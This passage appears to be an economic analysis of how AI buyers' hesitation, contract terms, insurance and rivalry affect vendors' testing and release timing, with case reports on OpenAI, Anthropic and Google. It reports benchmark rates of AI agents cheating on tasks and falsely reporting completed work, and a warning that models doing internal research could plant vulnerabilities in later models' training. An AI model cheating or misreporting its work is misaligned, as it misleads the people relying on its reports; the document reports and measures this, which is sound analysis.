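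Counting firms equally also understates how much of the economy uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but they accounted for 32% of employment. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

Other sources give very different figures because they measure different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Gallup asks employees about their own use, and Gartner (2026) surveyed organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million.

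| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, from Census data | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | The business paid for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Gallup | The employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | The employee uses AI at work every day | 16% |
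| Gartner | The organisation has scaled AI across several business units or put AI first | 22% |

Gartner's measure comes closest to measuring commitment, and it suggests that many large organisations are still in something like a long pilot. Yet 85% of the functional leaders in Gartner's survey planned to spend more on AI in 2026, so these organisations are not retreating. Businesses can also use AI with very little commitment. In North Carolina, 63% of the businesses that used AI had changed nothing in their operations to support it.

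Undecided businesses are the most likely to be waiting strategically. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that last winter 56.2% of US businesses did not plan to use AI within six months and another 22.2% were unsure. But the Census Bureau asked only the businesses with no plans for their reasons, so its survey is better evidence of why firms refuse AI, or have never considered it, than of why undecided firms hesitate.

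### The reasons non-users give

*How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith 2026) gives businesses' reasons for holding back in that state, which is close to the national average on the survey's main measures. BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, reports Eurostat figures on European firms that considered AI and decided against it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who do not use chatbots what their major reasons were. Respondents could give more than one reason. A dash marks a category for which the source gives no figure.

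| Kind of reason | North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI | EU firms that considered AI and decided against it | US adults who do not use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or return | Not applicable 63%; not mature enough 13% | Not useful 21% (2024) | Not interested 60%; inaccurate 45% |
| Price | Too expensive 7% | – | – |
| Safety and security | Privacy or security 22% | Data protection 53% | Use of personal information 54% |
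| Rules | – | Unclear legal consequences 54% | – |
| Skills and inertia | Lack of knowledge 22%; lack of skilled staff 6% | Lack of expertise 70% | Do not know how 29% |

A business that calls AI "not applicable" has probably refused it rather than postponed it. The 13% who find the technology immature are more likely to be waiting strategically, because a later model could change their minds. They make up about 7% of all businesses in the state.

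Few non-users mention price, although it causes many disputes between vendors and heavy users. This is probably because AI is cheap to try, and the bills become a problem only once a company relies on it.

A lack of capacity to research and test new tools can also slow buyers who have decided that they want AI. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, surveyed 123 senior managers and executives, and a third said this was their main obstacle. About 70% did not measure what AI achieved for them, so a similar firm waiting for proof of a return might not recognise it. Yen invests in companies that sell AI to businesses, and most of her respondents already use it.

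Legal uncertainty is the clearest reason European buyers might be waiting. The share of these firms that cited it rose only slightly, from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025. Clearer rules could bring some of them into the market, but most firms in this group also said they lacked expertise, so they might still not buy.

### How many would reward a safer vendor

The North Carolina figures imply that about 12% of all businesses there have no plans to use AI and cite privacy or security. The equivalent share in the European Union is about 8%, according to Euronews (2026). The 53% in the table is much higher because it covers only firms that considered AI and decided against it, which seem to be around one in seven European firms.

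Most of these firms are worried about their own data. A vendor could reassure them by promising not to train on that data, without testing whether its model helps criminals or escapes human control. Only 3.45% of European businesses gave ethical considerations as a reason for not using AI. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* also found that ethical concerns were a less common barrier than limited skills or no identified need, but more significant to the firms that had them.

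The 12% is a rough guide to potential demand for a safer product, and it could be too high or too low. It includes some firms that also think AI does not apply to their work, so they would not buy a safer version. But it leaves out undecided firms and existing customers, who might move to a safer vendor and spend more.

Individuals care more about safety when asked, but many use AI anyway. In an August 2026 survey for Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that developers or others could evaluate each release more carefully. Support was higher, at 78%, among people who used AI every day, so many people who want more careful releases are not holding back from using AI to get them.

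Just Capital surveyed 1,000 people online on a single day and did not draw a random sample, so small differences mean little. Its finding is compatible with the British survey, in which people who worried more about AI's effects on society tended to use it less themselves, because a person can support a pause without being very worried. About 55% of Just Capital's respondents said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, but only 17% said it would do so by a lot. Just Capital did not ask whether they would pay more or change vendor.

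Employees have even less influence over what their companies buy. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security. If their employer has already paid for licences, the vendor may see only low usage without learning the reason.

### What buyers would pay

Surveys of non-users do not measure willingness to pay for safety. There is little experimental evidence on what AI buyers would pay for a more thoroughly tested model, and the nearest evidence comes from other products.

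In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) had people buy real goods through a search engine that displayed privacy ratings for online shops. When the ratings were easy to see, people paid about 60 cents more for a $15 item from a shop that protected their privacy better. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment with 180 people that participants would pay significantly more for internet-connected devices whose labels showed better protection.

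Both experiments suggest that people will pay for safety if they can see it when they buy. But the protection was for the buyers themselves, who would probably pay less to protect strangers from fraud. Companies may also behave differently from individuals.

A small premium would not pay for much delay. If customers who provide a fifth of a vendor's revenue paid 4% more for a safer model, revenue would rise by 0.8%, or about three days' sales. Losing those customers would cost the vendor 20% of its revenue, so the threat of losing them would matter much more. Buyers can therefore probably influence testing more by refusing to sign without it than by paying extra for it.

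### What large customers negotiate

In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (autumn 2026), Palazzolo reported hearing many accounts of large companies renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to more spending, but some customers were now resisting.

The known disputes are mainly about money, including the discounts that Anthropic and OpenAI give in return for annual commitments. Managers at three software firms said that Anthropic ends the discount once a customer has used everything it committed to buy, and the customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices (recounted in Parekh 2026, *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*). The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes this as an opening for OpenAI,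 which has been more flexible.

Other sellers have responded to reluctant buyers in the same way. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports new discounts from Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday as customers became choosier about which tools they bought. The discounts are good evidence that hesitant buyers can get a better price, and sellers can compete on price without shortening testing.

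Advice to buyers also focuses on money and ease of exit. In *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) recommends written exit terms, a cap on renewal prices and an agreed baseline for measuring results. She also tells buyers to keep permissions and audit trails in-house and to settle who is accountable when an AI agent acts. Those last two terms would limit damage inside the buyer's business, but they would not require the vendor to test a model before launch. Sweeney is a consultant giving her opinion, so her article does not show how many contracts contain such terms.

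In memorandum M-25-22 (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI. Agencies are to seek terms that let them move their data and models, see how the vendor sets its prices, and keep the knowledge they need to run the system. Vendors also need an agency's explicit consent before they use its non-public data to train commercial models.

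Like pay-as-you-go contracts, these terms give an agency less reason to wait, but vendors must keep competing for its business after it signs. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, which could reward a vendor whose model passes. But the memorandum only restricts agencies' use of a system, so the vendor can still sell the same model to everyone else.

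### Silent waiting and stated conditions

A conditional commitment can put much more pressure on a vendor than the same number of buyers waiting in silence. In the earlier launch example with 90 contested buyers, a tenth of customers leave after a failure, and a vendor gains 3.1 buyers by skipping the last two months of tests. Suppose six of the 90 hold back because they worry about safety:

- If they stay out of the market without explanation, 84 contested buyers remain. The vendor still gains 2.9 buyers by launching early.
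- If they promise to buy only from a vendor that finishes its tests before launch, an early launch leaves the vendor with 44.7 buyers. Finishing the tests leaves it with 44.8, so it does slightly better to test.

Six buyers out of 90 can therefore change the decision by stating a condition, but they barely affect it by waiting. This result assumes that the six are as valuable as the other buyers and can check whether the vendor met the condition.

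Whether buyers delay a launch also depends on what they demand. If they ask only that their own version be fully tested, the vendor can launch for everyone else now and sell to the six in two months. It would then have nearly 48 buyers, more than if it had waited. The condition delays a risky launch only if it applies to the vendor's release to anyone, and few buyers have an obvious reason to ask for that much.

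In April 2025, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers. He wrote that fierce competition had led them to put new features ahead of security and rush out products, and he called on them to treat security as at least as important as launching new products. The letter concerned software in general, with AI as one of several worries. It stopped short of a conditional commitment because Opet set no test that suppliers had to pass and did not say that JPMorgan would stop buying from those that failed to improve.

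Many large companies may not have decided what they would ask for. Just Capital reviewed the public disclosures of 1,002 of the largest US-based companies and found that 23% had an AI policy that mentioned protecting personal data, while only 10% had one that addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. A company could still set stricter conditions in private contracts.

The law can make buyers demand more from suppliers. Since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier must help when an incident affects its service, and for critical functions the contract must also let the bank inspect and audit the supplier and give the bank a way to exit. Because all banks need these terms, a supplier cannot avoid them by finding a less demanding bank. But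 the Act is meant to keep financial firms running, so a bank could enforce every clause without learning whether an AI model helps criminals write malware.

Insurers can also affect how long buyers wait. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it then had no plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

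An insurance exclusion leaves the adopter to pay for more of the harm an AI system causes, including harm to outsiders who sue. This gives the adopter a reason to delay or to demand that the vendor agree to compensate it. But the vendor does not learn from the exclusion what would make its model insurable. It would have a much clearer incentive if an insurer covered only systems that had passed a specified audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up built on this idea, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

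### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Buyers can also use their power to weaken a vendor's precautions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. When Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its products. The department also moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within a day and said it respected similar principles.

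Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with the $16.28 billion the company earned in the first half of the year. The supply-chain label was a greater threat, and an ordinary buyer can't impose anything equivalent. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what a government can do than of what a bank or retailer can.

It also concerned how a customer could use existing models, so it does not show that pressure from buyers brings launches forward. But it shows that a large customer may demand fewer safeguards as a condition of its business, and that a rival may be ready to take the contract if a vendor refuses. Giving buyers more leverage would strengthen such customers as well as those who want more testing.

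### Telling a safe vendor from an unsafe one

A condition is of little use if the buyer cannot check whether the vendor has met it. Yen's respondents struggled to compare tools even for ordinary work, and testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes more specialised skills. Public tests can spread the cost of checking. In the game models, that cost determined whether users kept developers honest.

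In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they receive. Its results across 25 scenarios included:

| Model | Vendor | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
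| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to affect a purchase. A company whose agent falsely reports that it has finished a job suffers much of the harm itself, so cheating is one of the faults that competition on safety is most likely to reduce. But buyers would have to compare models rather than vendors, because Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

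A model with a low cheating rate can still be unsafe in other ways. For example, an agent could honestly complete a task that helps a fraudster. The rates also do not show how long a vendor tested its model before launch, and vendors might learn to do well in these scenarios without improving elsewhere. A public tracker can add to the pressure on the next release, but it usually provides results for the current one only after launch.

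Independent audits could cover what happens before a launch. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained that Illinois had passed the first state law to require annual audits of large developers of advanced AI. The requirement starts only in 2028, and until then a buyer that wants an independent view of a vendor's testing has to negotiate for it or rely on what the vendor and outside testers publish. Once the audits begin, one audit could span several releases, so it would help a buyer judge a vendor's general practices more than the particular model on offer.

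### Effects on releases

None of these demands is known to have made a vendor postpone an AI model or test it for longer, but customers have changed other vendor practices. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had stopped training on data from customers who paid for direct access to its models, because they clearly did not want it to. That change removed a reason for businesses to wait but did not affect when OpenAI launched its models.

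Microsoft's Recall is a closer example, although it is a feature of Windows rather than a new model. It regularly saves images of a user's screen so the user can search them later with AI. Microsoft planned to release it on new laptops in June 2024, but security researchers showed that an attacker could easily read the stored information. The company then made Recall optional, added encryption and postponed its general release until April 2025. The objections came from researchers, privacy advocates and the public rather than from buyers setting contract conditions, and the people most at risk were Microsoft's own customers.

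## Case reports: what AI companies did under pressure to release

When AI companies have shortened tests, hurried launches or loosened safety policies, they and the journalists covering them have usually cited rivals as the reason, and much less often hesitant customers. These pressures are hard to separate, because a rival's better model threatens a company mainly by attracting customers who are free to choose it.

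### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models for dangers. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. GPT-4 had six months of testing, but some testers now had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.

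OpenAI described its new approach to testing a few days later, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

This defence is reasonable up to a point. Automated tests can do in hours what would take a person weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a new generation of model. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, so they might miss a capability that took GPT-4's testers two months to notice.

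City AM reported that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, so the episode is fairly good evidence that rivalry can shorten testing. But it does not show that waiting buyers made the rivalry worse.

### Permission to follow a rival

The updated framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

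The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. Suppose a rival sells a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. Anyone who wants that help can already get it, so a second such model adds less danger than the first did. Several companies could reason this way and lower their safeguards one after another. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival would limit how far it lowered its own safeguards, and the public announcement would give customers a chance to object.

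The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after the reports of shortened testing, though the timing does not prove a connection. A rival's release triggers the clause, whether or not OpenAI is losing sales. Buyers could still affect whether OpenAI uses the clause. If they refused the rival's system, OpenAI would lose few customers by keeping its safeguards.

### Two code reds

In early December 2025 Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo after Google released its Gemini 3 model. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* attributed the alarm to slowing ChatGPT traffic and fear of losing customers to Google. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

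Accounts differ on whether the code red brought the launch forward. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* relays a report that OpenAI moved the launch forward from later in December because of competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that businesses such as Harvey and Zoom had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

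Both accounts could be true, since a company can hurry the launch of a finished model. If the original date was in December, OpenAI moved the release up by 20 days at most. Some employees reportedly wanted to postpone it to develop the model further, but there is no sign that OpenAI skipped safety tests to make the date. Simo said the model was better on nearly every measure of safety, including its responses to people in mental distress.

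This is the clearest case of uncommitted customers putting pressure on a launch date, because most ChatGPT users could move to Gemini in minutes. But OpenAI feared losing existing users, which is different from new buyers holding off. The memo also paused other projects, including advertising, so the same pressure sped up one product and delayed others. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared (Windows Central, *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*), so a vendor can react strongly to losses that it only expects.

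Google had declared its own code red three years earlier because ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business (Goldman, 2025). Until then, Google had been slow to release a chatbot, partly because it feared for its reputation. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that members of a safety team had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm, and that their manager had overruled them. The manager replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

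Bard's release is stronger evidence than GPT-5.2's that pressure can override a specific safety objection. It also shows that a huge customer base does not make a company feel secure if those customers can leave freely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

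Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation, saying that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models could pass most quick tests of biology knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide some protections that future models would need.

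The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
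| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as strong |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which may be the most likely situation.

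Customers do not appear in any of the conditions, but they could indirectly affect whether the conditions are met. If large buyers refused to buy from vendors that lacked strong safety measures, all of Anthropic's competitors might adopt such measures, and Anthropic would then have to delay until it matched them. A single careless competitor with enough other customers could prevent this.

### Models that companies held back

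Companies have also delayed models for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the grounds that Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. The delay therefore ended once rivals had caught up, and Anthropic's current promise to delay while it is in the lead would end in much the same way.

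Anthropic probably lost many consumers by waiting, because ChatGPT became the chatbot that most people tried first. But Kahn noted that by late 2025 Claude was especially popular with businesses for programming, and that by some measures it had overtaken OpenAI in that market.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are public. OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, concluded that even this copy was below its threshold for high risk, and released the original on August 5, about three weeks late. The model was free to download, so OpenAI lost little or no direct revenue by waiting, and the delay is weak evidence of what a vendor would do with a product that brought in money.

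Anthropic restricted a more valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get it, to help them repair important software. Other customers had to wait. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, although it might have grown faster if the model had been on general sale.

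Some precautions do not require a long delay. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It later wrote that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to do the same with the protections more capable models would need.

### Offers to undecided customers

Vendors can also win over hesitant buyers without releasing anything new. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered its Gemini tools for 47 cents per agency.

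At these prices, an agency gains almost nothing by waiting for a better deal, though it still has to pay for security reviews and training. These deals resemble the cheap first sales that theories of lock-in predict. But a low price did not guarantee Anthropic a lasting customer, since six months later the president ordered agencies to stop using its products.

Individuals can use most chatbots for free, so they can try them for as long as they like before paying. In November 2025 OpenAI also gave a free year of its paid ChatGPT Go plan to people in India who signed up during a promotion. For large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic provide forward-deployed engineers, who work with a customer's staff to build systems around the vendor's models. The engineers supply skills the customer lacks, and a lack of skills is a common reason for not using AI. They can also make it harder for the customer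 to switch vendors, because they have little reason to design a system that works equally well with a rival's model.

These cases suggest that vendors competing for undecided customers often cut prices and offer more help. That weakens the argument that waiting buyers mainly speed up releases, but a vendor can do these things and release faster at the same time. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the day after the announcement of its $1 offer.

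### Whether sales pay for training

Buyers who wait may slow a vendor partly by leaving it less money to spend on its next model. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers were under contract to provide only about $10.8 billion in future revenue, Kahn reported, which is less than the company earned in the second quarter alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's own purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, had reached about $895.4 billion by its amended filing of November 2.

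Customers were free to leave Anthropic, but Rijo puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

The third quarter of 2026 is a partial test of what happens when sales growth slows. The figures below combine Rijo's with those of Sacra, a research site for investors. The computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

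| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth | Computing and infrastructure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | $3.4 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | 64% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | 78% |

These costs cover both research and serving customers. They total about $8.9 billion for the first half, so the $9.7 billion that Kahn gave for research computing probably includes other research expenses.

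In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply, but its spending on computing grew faster than before. About $5 billion went on capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than the company pays under long-term contracts. This spending, together with $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

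Sales were still rising quickly, so this case does not test the effect of falling revenue. Some of the extra capacity must also have served the growing number of customer requests, so the figures do not show how much went into training.

Investors can also keep research going when sales disappoint. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had nearly all of it. Investors provide money in advance because they expect large sales later, so the effect of buyers' waiting depends on how investors interpret it. They may keep funding research if they think buyers will sign next year, but if they conclude that AI is worth less than they had believed, a vendor could find it hard to raise more money long before its cash runs out. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) argues that the valuations of such companies depend heavily on assumptions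 about the future.

The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible". If he is right, a fall in sales could make a company less cautious before it slowed the company down. However, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. That duty would help its directors justify a costly delay, but it sets no rule for when they must accept one.

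Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). More safety testing would not bring back customers who waited for that reason, because they would want the dispute settled.

### Models at work before anyone buys them

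Buyers can refuse a model only once it is on sale. By then, the vendor may already have used it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A company's internal models can also be more capable than any it has released, a gap that Fudenberg and Koh include in their model. Buyers therefore may not know how far the company's development has advanced.

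Anthropic's February policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Rijo reported that on November 2 the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to stronger security, detailed records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It has to delay its work only in the situations described earlier, which depend on its competitors.

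Internal use can also cause harm that a cautious buyer cannot avoid. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models if they misbehaved while doing its research. A bank that waited a year for a safer product might then buy one with a fault introduced during that year.

To have any influence at this stage, buyers would need to set conditions on how the vendor works as well as on what it sells. For instance, they could buy only from companies that let outside evaluators work inside them. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company was willing to accept such evaluators.

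### The call to slow down together

Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

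Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz read its filing as making everything except the evaluators conditional on the whole industry taking part. He also found that the company expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. This position fits the range of danger levels in Fudenberg and Koh's model where every firm would rather slow down together but none gains by going first. It would also fit a company that wanted to race and used its rivals as an excuse.

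Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company might do that to reassure investors regardless of its plans, so the filing is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if its rivals did slow down.

Buyers matter here because losing to a rival largely means losing customers to it. If many customers refused to switch to a reckless leader, a company would lose less by slowing down. It is unknown whether that would be enough to make any of these companies slow down.

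### The same release with different buyers

Each of these releases happened only once, with one set of buyers. To find out whether the risk of users switching to rivals led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier, a researcher would have to see OpenAI launch the same model against the same rivals, but with most of its users tied to long contracts.

Comparing two releases by the same company is the nearest substitute. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for safety tests, with few sales at stake. In December it reportedly hurried GPT-5.2 when it feared losing users. This is what the accelerator predicts, but the two models also differed in other ways. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-5.2 if something went wrong but could never recall the open-weight model, which alone might explain the extra tests.

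The cases that become public are probably also a biased sample. A hurried launch can leave unhappy employees who talk to journalists. A company that adds a month of testing because few customers are ready to buy has little reason to announce it, and outsiders who never knew the planned date would not notice the delay. News reports would therefore contain more examples of hurried launches than of delayed ones, even if both were equally common. Internal launch plans, test schedules and sales forecasts could correct this bias, but vendors rarely publish them.
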